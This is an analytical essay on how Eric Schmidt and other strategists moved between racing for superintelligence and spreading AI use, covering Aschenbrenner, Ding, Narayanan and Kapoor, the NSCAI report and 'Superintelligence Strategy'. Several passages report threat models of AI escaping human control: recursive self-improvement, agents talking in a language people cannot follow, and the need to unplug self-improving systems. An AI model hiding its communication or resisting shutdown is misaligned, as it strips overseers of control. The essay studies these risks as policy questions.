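# How Prominent AI Strategists Have Shifted Between Racing for Superintelligence and Spreading AI Use

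## The race framing and the diffusion framing

In March 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which treated superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) as an approaching national security problem. That August, he co-wrote a New York Times op-ed asking Silicon Valley to stop fixating on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks), and to use existing AI widely.

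Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, then was executive chairman of Google and later of its parent company, Alphabet, until January 2018. He chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which delivered its final report in 2021. That year he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and rivalry with China.

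Schmidt's two texts from 2025 frame AI and national power differently. In the race framing, the main contest is to reach AGI or superintelligence first, because the winner may gain a lasting lead. In the diffusion framing, national power will come mainly from how widely and how well a country uses AI, rather than from building the strongest model. Other strategists have also moved between the two. A shift here means a change in which framing an author puts first in their writing. It may or may not reflect a change of belief, and judging that requires knowing what each framing commits its holder to.

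### The argument for a race

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, and so on. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". This process, in which AI systems improve AI systems, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide audience, asked what would follow if one project reached superintelligence well ahead of the rest. That project might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer catch up or resist. Bostrom's main worry was whether anyone could control a superintelligent machine.

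Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the race framing its timeline and its rival. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, bases the framing on four claims, each of which depends on the one before.

Aschenbrenner starts from the claim that AGI is near. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's (2024) summary for a talk with him, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". OpenAI's models had gone from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, which he likens to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, together multiplying a model's effective resources roughly tenfold every year. With the added gains from turning chatbots into agents, he expected a second jump of the same size by 2027.

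In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AGI would then speed up its own improvement. This would require automating only AI research, which people do entirely on computers. He estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, who could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. The largest obstacle he sees is that researchers need computing power for experiments, and the supply would not grow in proportion to their number. He replies that he needs only a tenfold speed-up, which he thinks automated researchers could achieve by making fewer mistakes and choosing better experiments. He bases that figure on informal agreement from colleagues at AI labs that avoiding bugs and low-value runs would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He also reports an objection from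 a friend, James Bradbury, that he calls perhaps the most compelling he has heard. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little at the frontier, which casts doubt on how much more research effort would speed progress. Aschenbrenner allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may resist automation, but guesses that this would add a couple of years and that superintelligence would still arrive within the decade.

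The third claim is that the first to have superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years ahead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and had 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and had 20,000 to 50,000 dead. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be worth as much, because AI scientists would get through decades of military research in that time. He thinks it would probably suffice even against nuclear weapons, since better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the coalition's edge came from weapons its armies had already built in quantity and trained with, which depended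 on adoption as much as invention. Aschenbrenner would reply that robot factories could build weapons fast, and that superhuman hacking might disarm a rival before anyone had built much.

If all this holds, a lead of a few months matters, because AI might go from roughly human-level to far beyond it in that time. He thinks the size of the lead also matters for safety, since a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it can control its systems, which a country two months ahead would not dare to do.

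Aschenbrenner treats China as a competitor that has not yet started in earnest. He writes that "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, it could outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms from poorly guarded labs. In a decade, China has added about as much electricity capacity as the whole American system has. His forecast depends on a government's future choice, and the series has done worst on forecasts of that kind. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check on the predictions, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

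### The argument for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, comes to AI from economic history. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that who introduced the big inventions does little to explain why technological revolutions lift some countries over others.

The argument relies on what economists call a general-purpose technology. Ding told The Wire China that such a technology can keep improving for a long time, finds uses across the economy, and has its full effect only once other technologies change to accommodate it. Electricity is the standard example. Patent citations and job advertisements suggest to Ding that AI fits this description better than biotechnology or blockchain. He also divides technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (the first practical application) and diffusion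 (the spread of that application among users). Innovation may well decide who profits from a new drug, but Ding holds that for a general-purpose technology, a country's capacity to spread it, even to a small firm in Iowa, always matters most.

In the late twentieth century, Japanese firms won commanding shares of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States. The fear fitted an established theory in international relations that a country that dominates new industries earns monopoly profits from exports, reinvests them and pulls ahead. Japan did not pull ahead, because its businesses fell far behind American ones in adopting the computer, the general-purpose technology of the period, and it never sustained the productivity growth it needed. Ding attributes this gap to skills, arguing that the United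 States trained and attracted a wide base of software engineers and Japan did not. Relative poverty cannot explain much of the gap, since Japan was rich by then. Ding explains the American rise between 1870 and 1914 the same way. Britain and Germany led in science, notably in chemicals, but American manufacturers spread the use of interchangeable parts from firearms to sewing machines and bicycles.

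A country preparing for AI therefore needs a large pool of average engineers more than it needs a few brilliant ones. On this measure Ding rated the United States above China, contrary to the common belief that the United States is better at inventing technology and China at deploying it. China ranked around the world's top ten on indicators of innovation but closer to fortieth on indicators of diffusion. It had 29 universities with at least one researcher published at an established AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. The diffusion framing does not by itself imply that China is winning at diffusion, so that claim needs separate evidence.

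Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based a general view of AI on the historical pattern in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The word "normal" is misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They argue that better AI methods do not quickly produce economic or social effects, because companies must first build applications, and people and organisations must then change how they work. Factory owners, for example, saw little benefit from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in early figures on generative AI. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They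 expected the transformation to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their case would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because testing, regulation, tacit knowledge and habit would still cause delays. So they disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about whether self-improving AI would lead to overwhelming power. They also doubt that the usual idea of superintelligence is coherent, because they think AI systems should be compared with people who have AI to help them. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This leaves a gap where the race framing is strongest, since the decisive advantage Aschenbrenner describes is military, and evidence about hospitals and offices does not settle what a military could do with a two-year lead.

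The choice of precedents is another weakness, because steam engines and dynamos could not do research or supply the skilled labour needed to adopt them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects to inferring continuity with past technologies from the claim that "impacts arrive gradually".

By November 2026 the position had absorbed some of this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, and placed it on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. They say many heads of AI companies take the power seriously but neglect the bottlenecks, while defenders of existing professions and rules do the reverse. They want to take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and give recursive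 self-improvement its own research programme. The 2025 essay had covered it in a short passage, which described a gradual increase in automation as more likely. They still doubt that recursive self-improvement has arrived. They argue that AI does far better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. They still claim that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace, but their advice has become more urgent and now includes serious reform of institutions.

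### What each framing asks of a government

The sharpest disagreement is over chips. Aschenbrenner calls the American export controls "incredibly prescient" and wants the largest computing clusters on American soil, with the labs secured against spies. Narayanan and Kapoor class export controls with other attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They advise governments to reject that approach because the knowledge is already widespread, the costs keep falling, and relying on a few guarded systems leaves the world vulnerable if one of them leaks. In 2023, Matt O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* had already warned that belief in imminent superintelligence could push decisions on chip restrictions towards extreme options whose benefits might not justify their consequences.

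People divide in much the same way over open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) for anyone to use. Someone who thinks that the theft of weights could lose the race can hardly favour giving the best ones away. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open releases because they promote competition and put AI in the hands of defenders. They admit that the policy might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

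The two framings differ much less on energy. Aschenbrenner writes in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* that the race means raising American electricity production by tens of percent. Narayanan and Kapoor want a more reliable grid because it helps with both training and running models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, but calls the lead fragile as constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition tighten.

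Training the workforce is central to the diffusion framing and nearly absent from the race framing. In *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), a review of Ding's book for the IMF's magazine, Wellisz concludes that governments should build large pools of engineering skill, since no country can monopolise a technology like AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments also support AI literacy and open government data, in which private firms tend to underinvest. In Aschenbrenner's argument, the people who matter are the few hundred researchers at a leading lab, and AI systems will soon outnumber them.

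Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty with China "fanciful". He argues that if a few months' lead decides everything, each side has too much to gain by cheating. Only once the United States was clearly winning would he offer China a deal, promising non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules against proliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor see less need for such a deal. They argue that a country that deploys unsafe AI mostly harms itself, so outside the military field the right comparison is with nuclear power, which set off no arms race. They still list international cooperation among the measures worth taking whatever AI turns out to be.

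A government could do much of what both framings recommend. Aschenbrenner expects growing AI revenue to draw in the trillions of dollars that the clusters will cost, so wide commercial use helps to pay for the race. Someone who gave the race argument a one-in-three chance of being right could also reasonably press for rapid adoption in the meantime. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* even accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right because AI is not normal, since defenders need it quickly. But secrecy conflicts with open release, and tight chip controls conflict with a general rejection of non-proliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable". An author who shifts from calling for power plants to calling for trained engineers may therefore not have changed their mind, but a shift from guarding the best models to giving them away is harder to explain without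 a change of mind.

### Five questions for any text

The race and diffusion framings differ mainly on five questions, which readers can use to compare texts that use the same words for different things.

| Question | Typical answer in the race framing | Typical answer in the diffusion framing |
|---|---|---|
| What is the prize? | Superintelligence, and the military dominance it brings | Productivity gains across the whole economy |
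| When does it come? | Within a few years | Over decades, as organisations adapt |
| Is the lead lasting? | Yes, perhaps after only months | A lead in invention soon leaks away; a lead in skills and adoption can last |
| What is China pursuing? | AGI, or it will be once its leaders see the stakes | Varies: Ding saw a drive for innovation and weak diffusion, others see wide deployment |
| What should the United States do first? | Secure the labs, control chips, build clusters at home | Train people, reform institutions, get AI into ordinary firms |

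A writer can change one of these answers without changing the others. They may expect the same prize at the same date but change their view of what the United States should do first, perhaps because China's policy looks different or because the task they used to put first seems to be going well. Moving the date from a few years to several decades away is a bigger change, because how much a lead of a few months matters depends on the date.

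## Schmidt's writing on AI and China, 2016 to 2024

Schmidt's early writing on AI had little to do with superintelligence or China. In June 2016, when he was executive chairman of Alphabet, he wrote *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* for Fortune with Sebastian Thrun, who had worked with him on Google's self-driving cars. Google's AlphaGo program had recently beaten Go champion Lee Sedol, and some public figures were calling for urgent measures against a future AI disaster. Schmidt and Thrun (2016) replied by listing what AI already did, such as detecting card fraud, ranking search results and translating.

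They thought the doomsday scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration" and mentioned Google's research on how people could interrupt an AI system. But AI at the time did well only at narrow, repetitive tasks with many examples to learn from, and they thought its possibilities far outweighed the "hypothetical, long-term concerns". They called AI a global effort, named no rival country, and praised Google for publishing TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, so that researchers everywhere could build on it. The essay's emphasis on present uses is close to the diffusion framing, but it is about human welfare rather than national power.

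### The 2017 warning about China

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan for AI. That November, Schmidt discussed it with officials, researchers and company staff at a summit of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the CNAS transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he says that under the plan China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

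People soon mistook these dates for Schmidt's own forecast, as in the Defense One headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). His own prediction was milder. Asked about the next five years, he expected the American lead to continue while China caught up "extremely quickly", so that the two might end up at about the same level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. The 2025 date came from the Chinese government's plan, so it is not a test of Schmidt's forecast.

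His remedies were a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, including Iranians. He compared the moment to Sputnik and to Eisenhower's interstate highways. He also spent much of the talk on adoption, where he said many of the gains were "all right in front of you". Soldiers spent hours watching scenes that did not change, which he thought computer vision did better, and they retyped data from one screen into another because their systems did not connect. Military software could take five to thirty years to go from specification to delivery.

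A questioner then asked about a future conflict between one country's superintelligence and another's. Schmidt put this in the "movie department" because, he said, nobody was building such systems or would in the next few years. But he said that if anyone invented general intelligence, it would be DeepMind, Alphabet's London laboratory. He disliked the term "arms race", partly because, according to Defense One, he thought it limiting to define AI as a weapon. He also doubted that export restrictions would work, because many people understood the mathematics and AI had no equivalent of fissile material to control.

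By 2020 he was using the word "race" himself. That August he and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of US-China relations, published a commentary called "Is China Winning the AI Race?". According to the summary in Project Syndicate's *Eric Schmidt*, a list of his commentaries, they worried that too many Americans wrongly believed their country's technological supremacy was unassailable. Later that month he told a think-tank audience that only government could pay for the research the United States needed. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, reported the remarks and noted that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups and held a large stake in Alphabet. In both cases the goal was leadership in technology generally rather than reaching AGI first.

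### The commission's report of 2021

Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which gave its 756-page final report to the President and Congress in March 2021. The fifteen commissioners included senior people from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the Microsoft and Google members abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. The report is imperfect evidence of Schmidt's own views because so many people negotiated it. The covering letter is better evidence, since only Schmidt and his vice chair, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, signed it.

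The report's best-known goal was for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* defines this as having shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that can use it, faster purchasing, and new ways of fighting designed around AI. The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to give up weapons poorly suited to AI-enabled warfare. They considered the shortage of technical talent the greatest obstacle, and proposed a civilian reserve corps of experts and a Digital Service Academy to train government staff. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work added that the business leaders on the commission found the government's slowness especially frustrating because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI.

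By a rough count from the chapter summaries, five of the sixteen chapters in NSCAI's *The Final Report* are mainly about government adoption of AI: the two on defence, and those on intelligence, government talent and confidence in AI systems. Most of the second half is about national competition, with chapters on research funding, chips, intellectual property, allies and technology protection. Neither the chapter summaries nor the executive summary mentions AGI.

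NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the background chapter on the technology, describes an "age of deployed AI" and discusses AGI in a short passage on more general AI, which begins by noting that existing systems had only narrow skills. In a fuller version, drafted in January 2021, the NSCAI staff and commissioners expected more general AI to have an enormous economic and security impact "if achieved", but thought the breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They still wanted the United States to work towards it. That is one paragraph in a very long document, and none of the main recommendations depends on it.

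The report still differs from Jeffrey Ding's diffusion framing. Ding's argument relies on AI resembling electricity, whereas the commissioners wrote that AI was "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". They cared most about adoption by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and offered little for small firms like the one in Iowa that Ding describes. They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to control exports of chip-making equipment together with its allies, which contrasted with Schmidt's doubts in 2017. They also concluded that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages".

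The commissioners seem to have meant that last claim to be about being first to use AI, since the NSCAI draft gave the advantage to "whoever translates AI developments into applications first". Read without that context, the claim could come from Leopold Aschenbrenner.

The commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. In their letter, Schmidt and Work estimated that reviving American chip-making would cost perhaps $35 billion, and they expected hundreds of billions in federal spending overall. They justified this by comparing it to building the interstate highways, a comparison Schmidt had used in 2017, which is a small sign that the letter was in his own voice. Schmidt's *AI, Great Power Competition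 & National Security* (2022), which he wrote alone for the journal Daedalus, covers much of the same ground. A later commentary, *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, credits his talks and leadership in these years with reshaping how Americans understood national security.

### The Kissinger books and "Innovation Power"

Schmidt wrote two books for general readers with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. *The Age of AI* (2021), with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher as third author, is about how AI affects human knowledge, politics and war. Schmidt later singled out its warning about automated warfare and about connecting AI to nuclear command. The commission had a similar worry, and wanted Russia and China to join the United States in committing that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Schmidt therefore supported a few agreements with China even in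 2021, when he was most intent on winning a competition with it.

*Genesis* (2024), which Schmidt and Kissinger wrote with the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out a year after Kissinger's death. When Schmidt talked about AI regulation that December, he recalled that Kissinger had felt strongly that the future of intelligence "should not be left to people like me". Schmidt's books with Kissinger are poor evidence of whether he favored the race or diffusion framing, because they are mostly about human control over AI. They do show that he was writing about which decisions machines should never make several years before he began to talk about self-improving systems.

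His policy writing between the two books was about the speed of innovation. In December 2022 he argued in Diplomatic Courier's *The Global Struggle for Tech Mastery* that Ukraine was winning the first digitally networked war because it used software, open-source technology and decentralised operations well. This is an argument about adoption, since Ukraine had not invented most of what it used. He named the idea "innovation power" in an essay for Foreign Affairs' *Innovation power* (2023), an issue that took its title from his piece. He meant a country's ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technologies, so the term covers both framings without ranking them. According to Cunningham (2023), in *Eric Schmidt on Benefits, Challenges of AI*, he told a Harvard audience that autumn that he expected innovation power to replace soft power in world politics and that the United States was ahead of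 China in AI.

### Agents, AGI and the plug in 2024

In 2024 Schmidt turned to what AI would soon be able to do by itself. He told Nathan Gardels, in Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, that three developments were coming together. Models would accept far longer prompts, so people could feed an answer back in and ask for the next step. In this way, within five years, a model could work through a thousand-step recipe in medicine or materials science. There would be millions of agents, which he defined as language models that can learn something new and act on it. And models would write working software on request. At some point the agents would begin to work together, perhaps in their own language that people could not follow, and he suggested that people might then have to shut them down. He expected this new world "within five years, not 10".

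Schmidt also described recursive self-improvement as a long-term threat that he and his contacts in China were "not ready to talk to anybody about", because nobody understood it yet. But he was sure it was coming, whereas in 2017 he had treated such ideas as material for films.

His view of open technology had changed too. On a recent visit to China, essentially all the work he saw had started from open-source Western models, and their spread worried him more than China's access to chips. He could consistently have welcomed TensorFlow and feared these models, since TensorFlow was a programming tool and not a trained model. But his reasoning still differed, because he treated worldwide access as the benefit in 2016 and the danger in 2024. He imagined a future in which a few extremely powerful computers would sit on army bases behind barbed wire and machine guns, while many weaker systems would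 be broadly available. That future has room for both a race to build the guarded computers and the diffusion of the weaker systems.

In the same interview he put China about two years behind the United States, held back by American export controls. He called the controls a "cost tax" because a Chinese company could do the same work with a larger number of slower chips. By November 2024 he had reversed his view of who was ahead. Mao and Patel reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* that at a Harvard forum moderated by Allison, he said the United States was falling behind. He cited China's larger electricity supply, its subsidies and its success in assembling enough chips despite the controls. The electricity and subsidies were hardly new in 2024, so if evidence changed his mind, it must have been mostly the evidence about chips.

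At that forum he also made nearly the full argument for a race. He said an AGI could work as an "AI scientist" and make discoveries far faster than people do, so the first country to have one would enjoy "a very, very profound advantage". Even a lead of a few months could "get amplified". Aschenbrenner had published the same mechanism in June. In the remarks that Mao and Patel quote, Schmidt does not go as far as Aschenbrenner, because he never claims that the winner's advantage would be decisive. He still wanted an agreement with China to keep AI systems from launching attacks on their own.

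A month later, Schmidt told ABC News, "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). In the same interview, he looked forward to everyone having the equivalent of a polymath in their pocket. The next day, Project Syndicate published his commentary on how the United States could secure enough power for AI.

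Schmidt's November and December remarks are hard to reconcile. If a few months' lead is worth so much, a country whose system has begun to improve itself has a strong reason not to unplug it, unless it knows that its rival will stop as well. Schmidt suggested a "no-surprise rule" that might help, under which each side would tell the other before training something completely new. But he thought actual treaties with China would be very difficult, and the rule would not oblige either side to stop.

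### The five questions, 2021 and 2024

| Question | The commission's report, 2021 | Schmidt's statements, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the prize? | Military and economic strength from putting AI to use, and leadership in technology generally | AGI that works as a scientist and speeds up all other research |
| When does it come? | AI-readiness by 2025; more general AI "decades away" in the draft | Cooperating agents within five years; no firm date for AGI |
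| Is the lead lasting? | First movers gain, but the American lead was shrinking | A few months' lead can grow |
| What is China pursuing? | World leadership in AI within a decade, with military use and surveillance | Large models like the American ones; two years behind, then ahead |
| What should the United States do first? | Get the government using AI, build up talent, fund research and chip-making | Secure electricity, fund university computing, limit the spread of the strongest models |

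The largest changes are in the first two rows. General AI got one paragraph in a background chapter of the report, but three years later Schmidt treated it as the technology that might decide the balance of power. Self-improvement was absent from the report's main recommendations and later became a reason to be ready to unplug AI systems. ChatGPT came out during those three years, in November 2022, and many other people moved their forecasts earlier after it. The simplest explanation for this part of the shift is therefore that Schmidt really came to expect these developments sooner.

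Other parts of his position changed little. China was the competitor in every policy text from 2017 on, even as his estimate of who was ahead kept changing. He still wanted the state to pay for what companies and universities could not, which in 2017 and 2021 had meant basic research and chip factories. In 2024 he called hardware for universities a national priority and complained that America did not subsidise key industries as China did. The commission had worried most about talent, and he still saw plenty of it in universities that could not afford the computers to make use of it.

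In his 2024 statements, Schmidt almost stopped discussing AI adoption by government and ordinary firms. This is weaker evidence of a change in his views than it looks, because the report was a long written plan for government, while the later statements were mostly answers to interviewers who wanted to hear about frontier AI. He had been telling the Pentagon since 2017 to use the AI it could already get, so his August 2025 op-ed was not the reversal it would seem to be from his November 2024 remarks alone.

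## Superintelligence as a security problem, January to July 2025

Schmidt began 2025 by asking for more open-source AI. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose weights anyone could download. In a Washington Post op-ed on 28 January, Schmidt called DeepSeek's rise "a turning point" in the global AI race. According to Xinhua's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025), he argued that China could now compete with the big American companies while using fewer resources. He urged the United States to do more open-source work and invest in infrastructure such as Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank, and the leading labs to share their training methods. In February, Benzinga reported, he warned that Western universities might struggle to afford closed models, which would hold back science.

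The op-ed is already partly about adoption. Huge data centres mainly serve the race to build the strongest model, but open models affect who gets to use AI, because a university or a small company can run them without paying a lab for access. The op-ed's support for open models was also a change from 2024, when Schmidt worried about Chinese developers building on open Western models. DeepSeek weakened the grounds for that worry, since withholding American models achieves less once China has good ones of its own.

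### The prize, and the case against a Manhattan Project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt co-wrote in March with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, is far more alarming. Hendrycks, the lead author, directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that comparing AI to electricity misses its "grave national security implications", and they prefer to compare it to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Jeffrey Ding's argument for diffusion relies on the electricity comparison, so the paper departs from his framing in its introduction.

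They think a country could gain a decisive advantage through what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI systems doing AI research without human help. At present AI only assists human researchers. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do the work of a million people, which is a hundredth of Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate for 2027. But their argument, like his, requires only a tenfold speed-up in research. If the process kept accelerating, it could produce superintelligence. Even if it levelled off, it might put one country ahead for years or indefinitely.

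Superintelligence would then speed up all military research. A state with what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence still held, for instance by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon. A "strategic monopoly" would break nuclear deterrence too, for instance through a missile defence that could stop any retaliation. The paper compares the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner describes much the same advantage, and the paper cites his essays as an aggressive call to seize it.

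One of the paper's examples weakens the claim. Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany used them more systematically in the Second. The paper concedes that how quickly a country could build a complete missile defence designed by a superintelligence might depend on its existing industry. A state could therefore be first to superintelligence and still need years to gain a decisive advantage from it, which would give its rivals time to respond. The paper uses the example to argue for military adoption and does not consider how it affects the value of being first.

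Hendrycks and his co-authors take seriously the power that superintelligence could give a country, but they oppose trying to seize it. They reject the "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed in November 2024. They picture it as a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, that satellites would easily spot. They argue that China would not wait for the project to finish, since success would leave China at America's mercy and failure might release an AI that nobody controlled. They expect such a project typically to end in extreme escalation.

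The danger of losing control is a separate reason not to hurry. The authors think a country that ran an intelligence recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, because nobody can repeatedly test the later stages without risking disaster. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The authors fear that governments in a race would accept a risk of ten per cent or more.

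They also reject two other strategies. They argue that lifting all restrictions on AI would give dangerous capabilities to terrorists and hostile states. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and no one could check whether the other side had stopped.

Fortune (2025) reported that the authors wanted broadly distributed research, with governments, companies and universities working together. That description makes their proposal sound gentler than it is, because they treat an international research consortium as a variant of the monopoly strategy they reject, and their alternative depends on the threat of sabotage.

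### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the threat of sabotage between rival states Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that a state has a strong reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it is complete, because both possible outcomes threaten the state's survival. The rival could lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger every country, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else.

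*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that a rival state would be able to sabotage such a project. Large data centres are hard to protect, and burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could begin with spying, move on to covert interference and then to open cyberattacks, and in the worst case attack physically. A government that expected this would not bid for sole control, because the bid would probably fail. The hope is for a standoff that delays superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations.

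*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. The abstract says it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, the introduction that it "could emerge", and an appendix that it "may soon exist". If the deterrent already works, racing for sole control is pointless today, but if states still have to build it, one of them could get far ahead in the meantime. The appendix also says the paper does not advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compares it to Cold War studies of mutual assured destruction, which analysed nuclear war without recommending it. But the paper does advise states to improve their means of disabling rival projects, so MAIM is partly a proposal.

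Much of their advice is about keeping the standoff from turning into a war. They say governments should tell one another in advance what they would regard as a threat and how they would respond. Governments should also build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both remained vulnerable. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. Another suggestion is that AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, so that the host country could keep its other secrets.

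"Superintelligence Strategy" presents the standoff as temporary. Its conclusion expresses the hope that growing wealth will improve relations between the great powers, which could then jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion and share the benefits. The paper still favors building superintelligence eventually, provided no country gets it alone.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and his co-authors consider terrorists less predictable than governments, and so harder to deter. The second part of their strategy, non-proliferation, aims to deny terrorists the means to attack. They want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identified the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. Chips could also report their own location and shut down if someone moved them to an unauthorised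 country. The strategy focuses on chips because officials can count and track physical objects, and because computing power is a good predictor of performance. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

Aschenbrenner wants labs to secure model weights against Chinese spies. Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to be able to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders, but think it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Trying could take years and would drive away Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues are more afraid that someone will publish weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because nobody can take back published weights. Their advice fits the rest of their strategy, which assumes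 that several powers will have strong AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" accepts that open models have clear benefits and can even help safety research, but calls for an international ban on releasing any model with the skills of an expert virologist. This position is compatible with Schmidt's January op-ed, since most open models would fall below that threshold. The two texts are harder to reconcile on training methods. In January Schmidt urged labs to share them, but the March paper lists "research ideas" beside model weights as the main information to protect. He may have meant that labs should share ordinary methods and guard the most dangerous ones, but the paper doesn't make this distinction.

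### What the paper recommends on adoption

Adoption belongs to the third part of the strategy, competitiveness. *Superintelligence Strategy* states in its executive summary that "successful AI adoption will be a determining factor in national strength". It adds in a diagram caption that fast but prudent adoption, in both the economy and the armed forces, will become critical to a country's strength. Schmidt, a co-author, made these strong claims five months before his August op-ed.

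The detailed advice on adoption is mostly military. It sets three short-term priorities for "AI diffusion in the military": a drone supply that does not depend on Chinese parts, AI in command and control, and AI in offensive cyber operations. The authors worry that officers will start approving whatever the system recommends, and would require human approval for the most serious or escalatory attacks.

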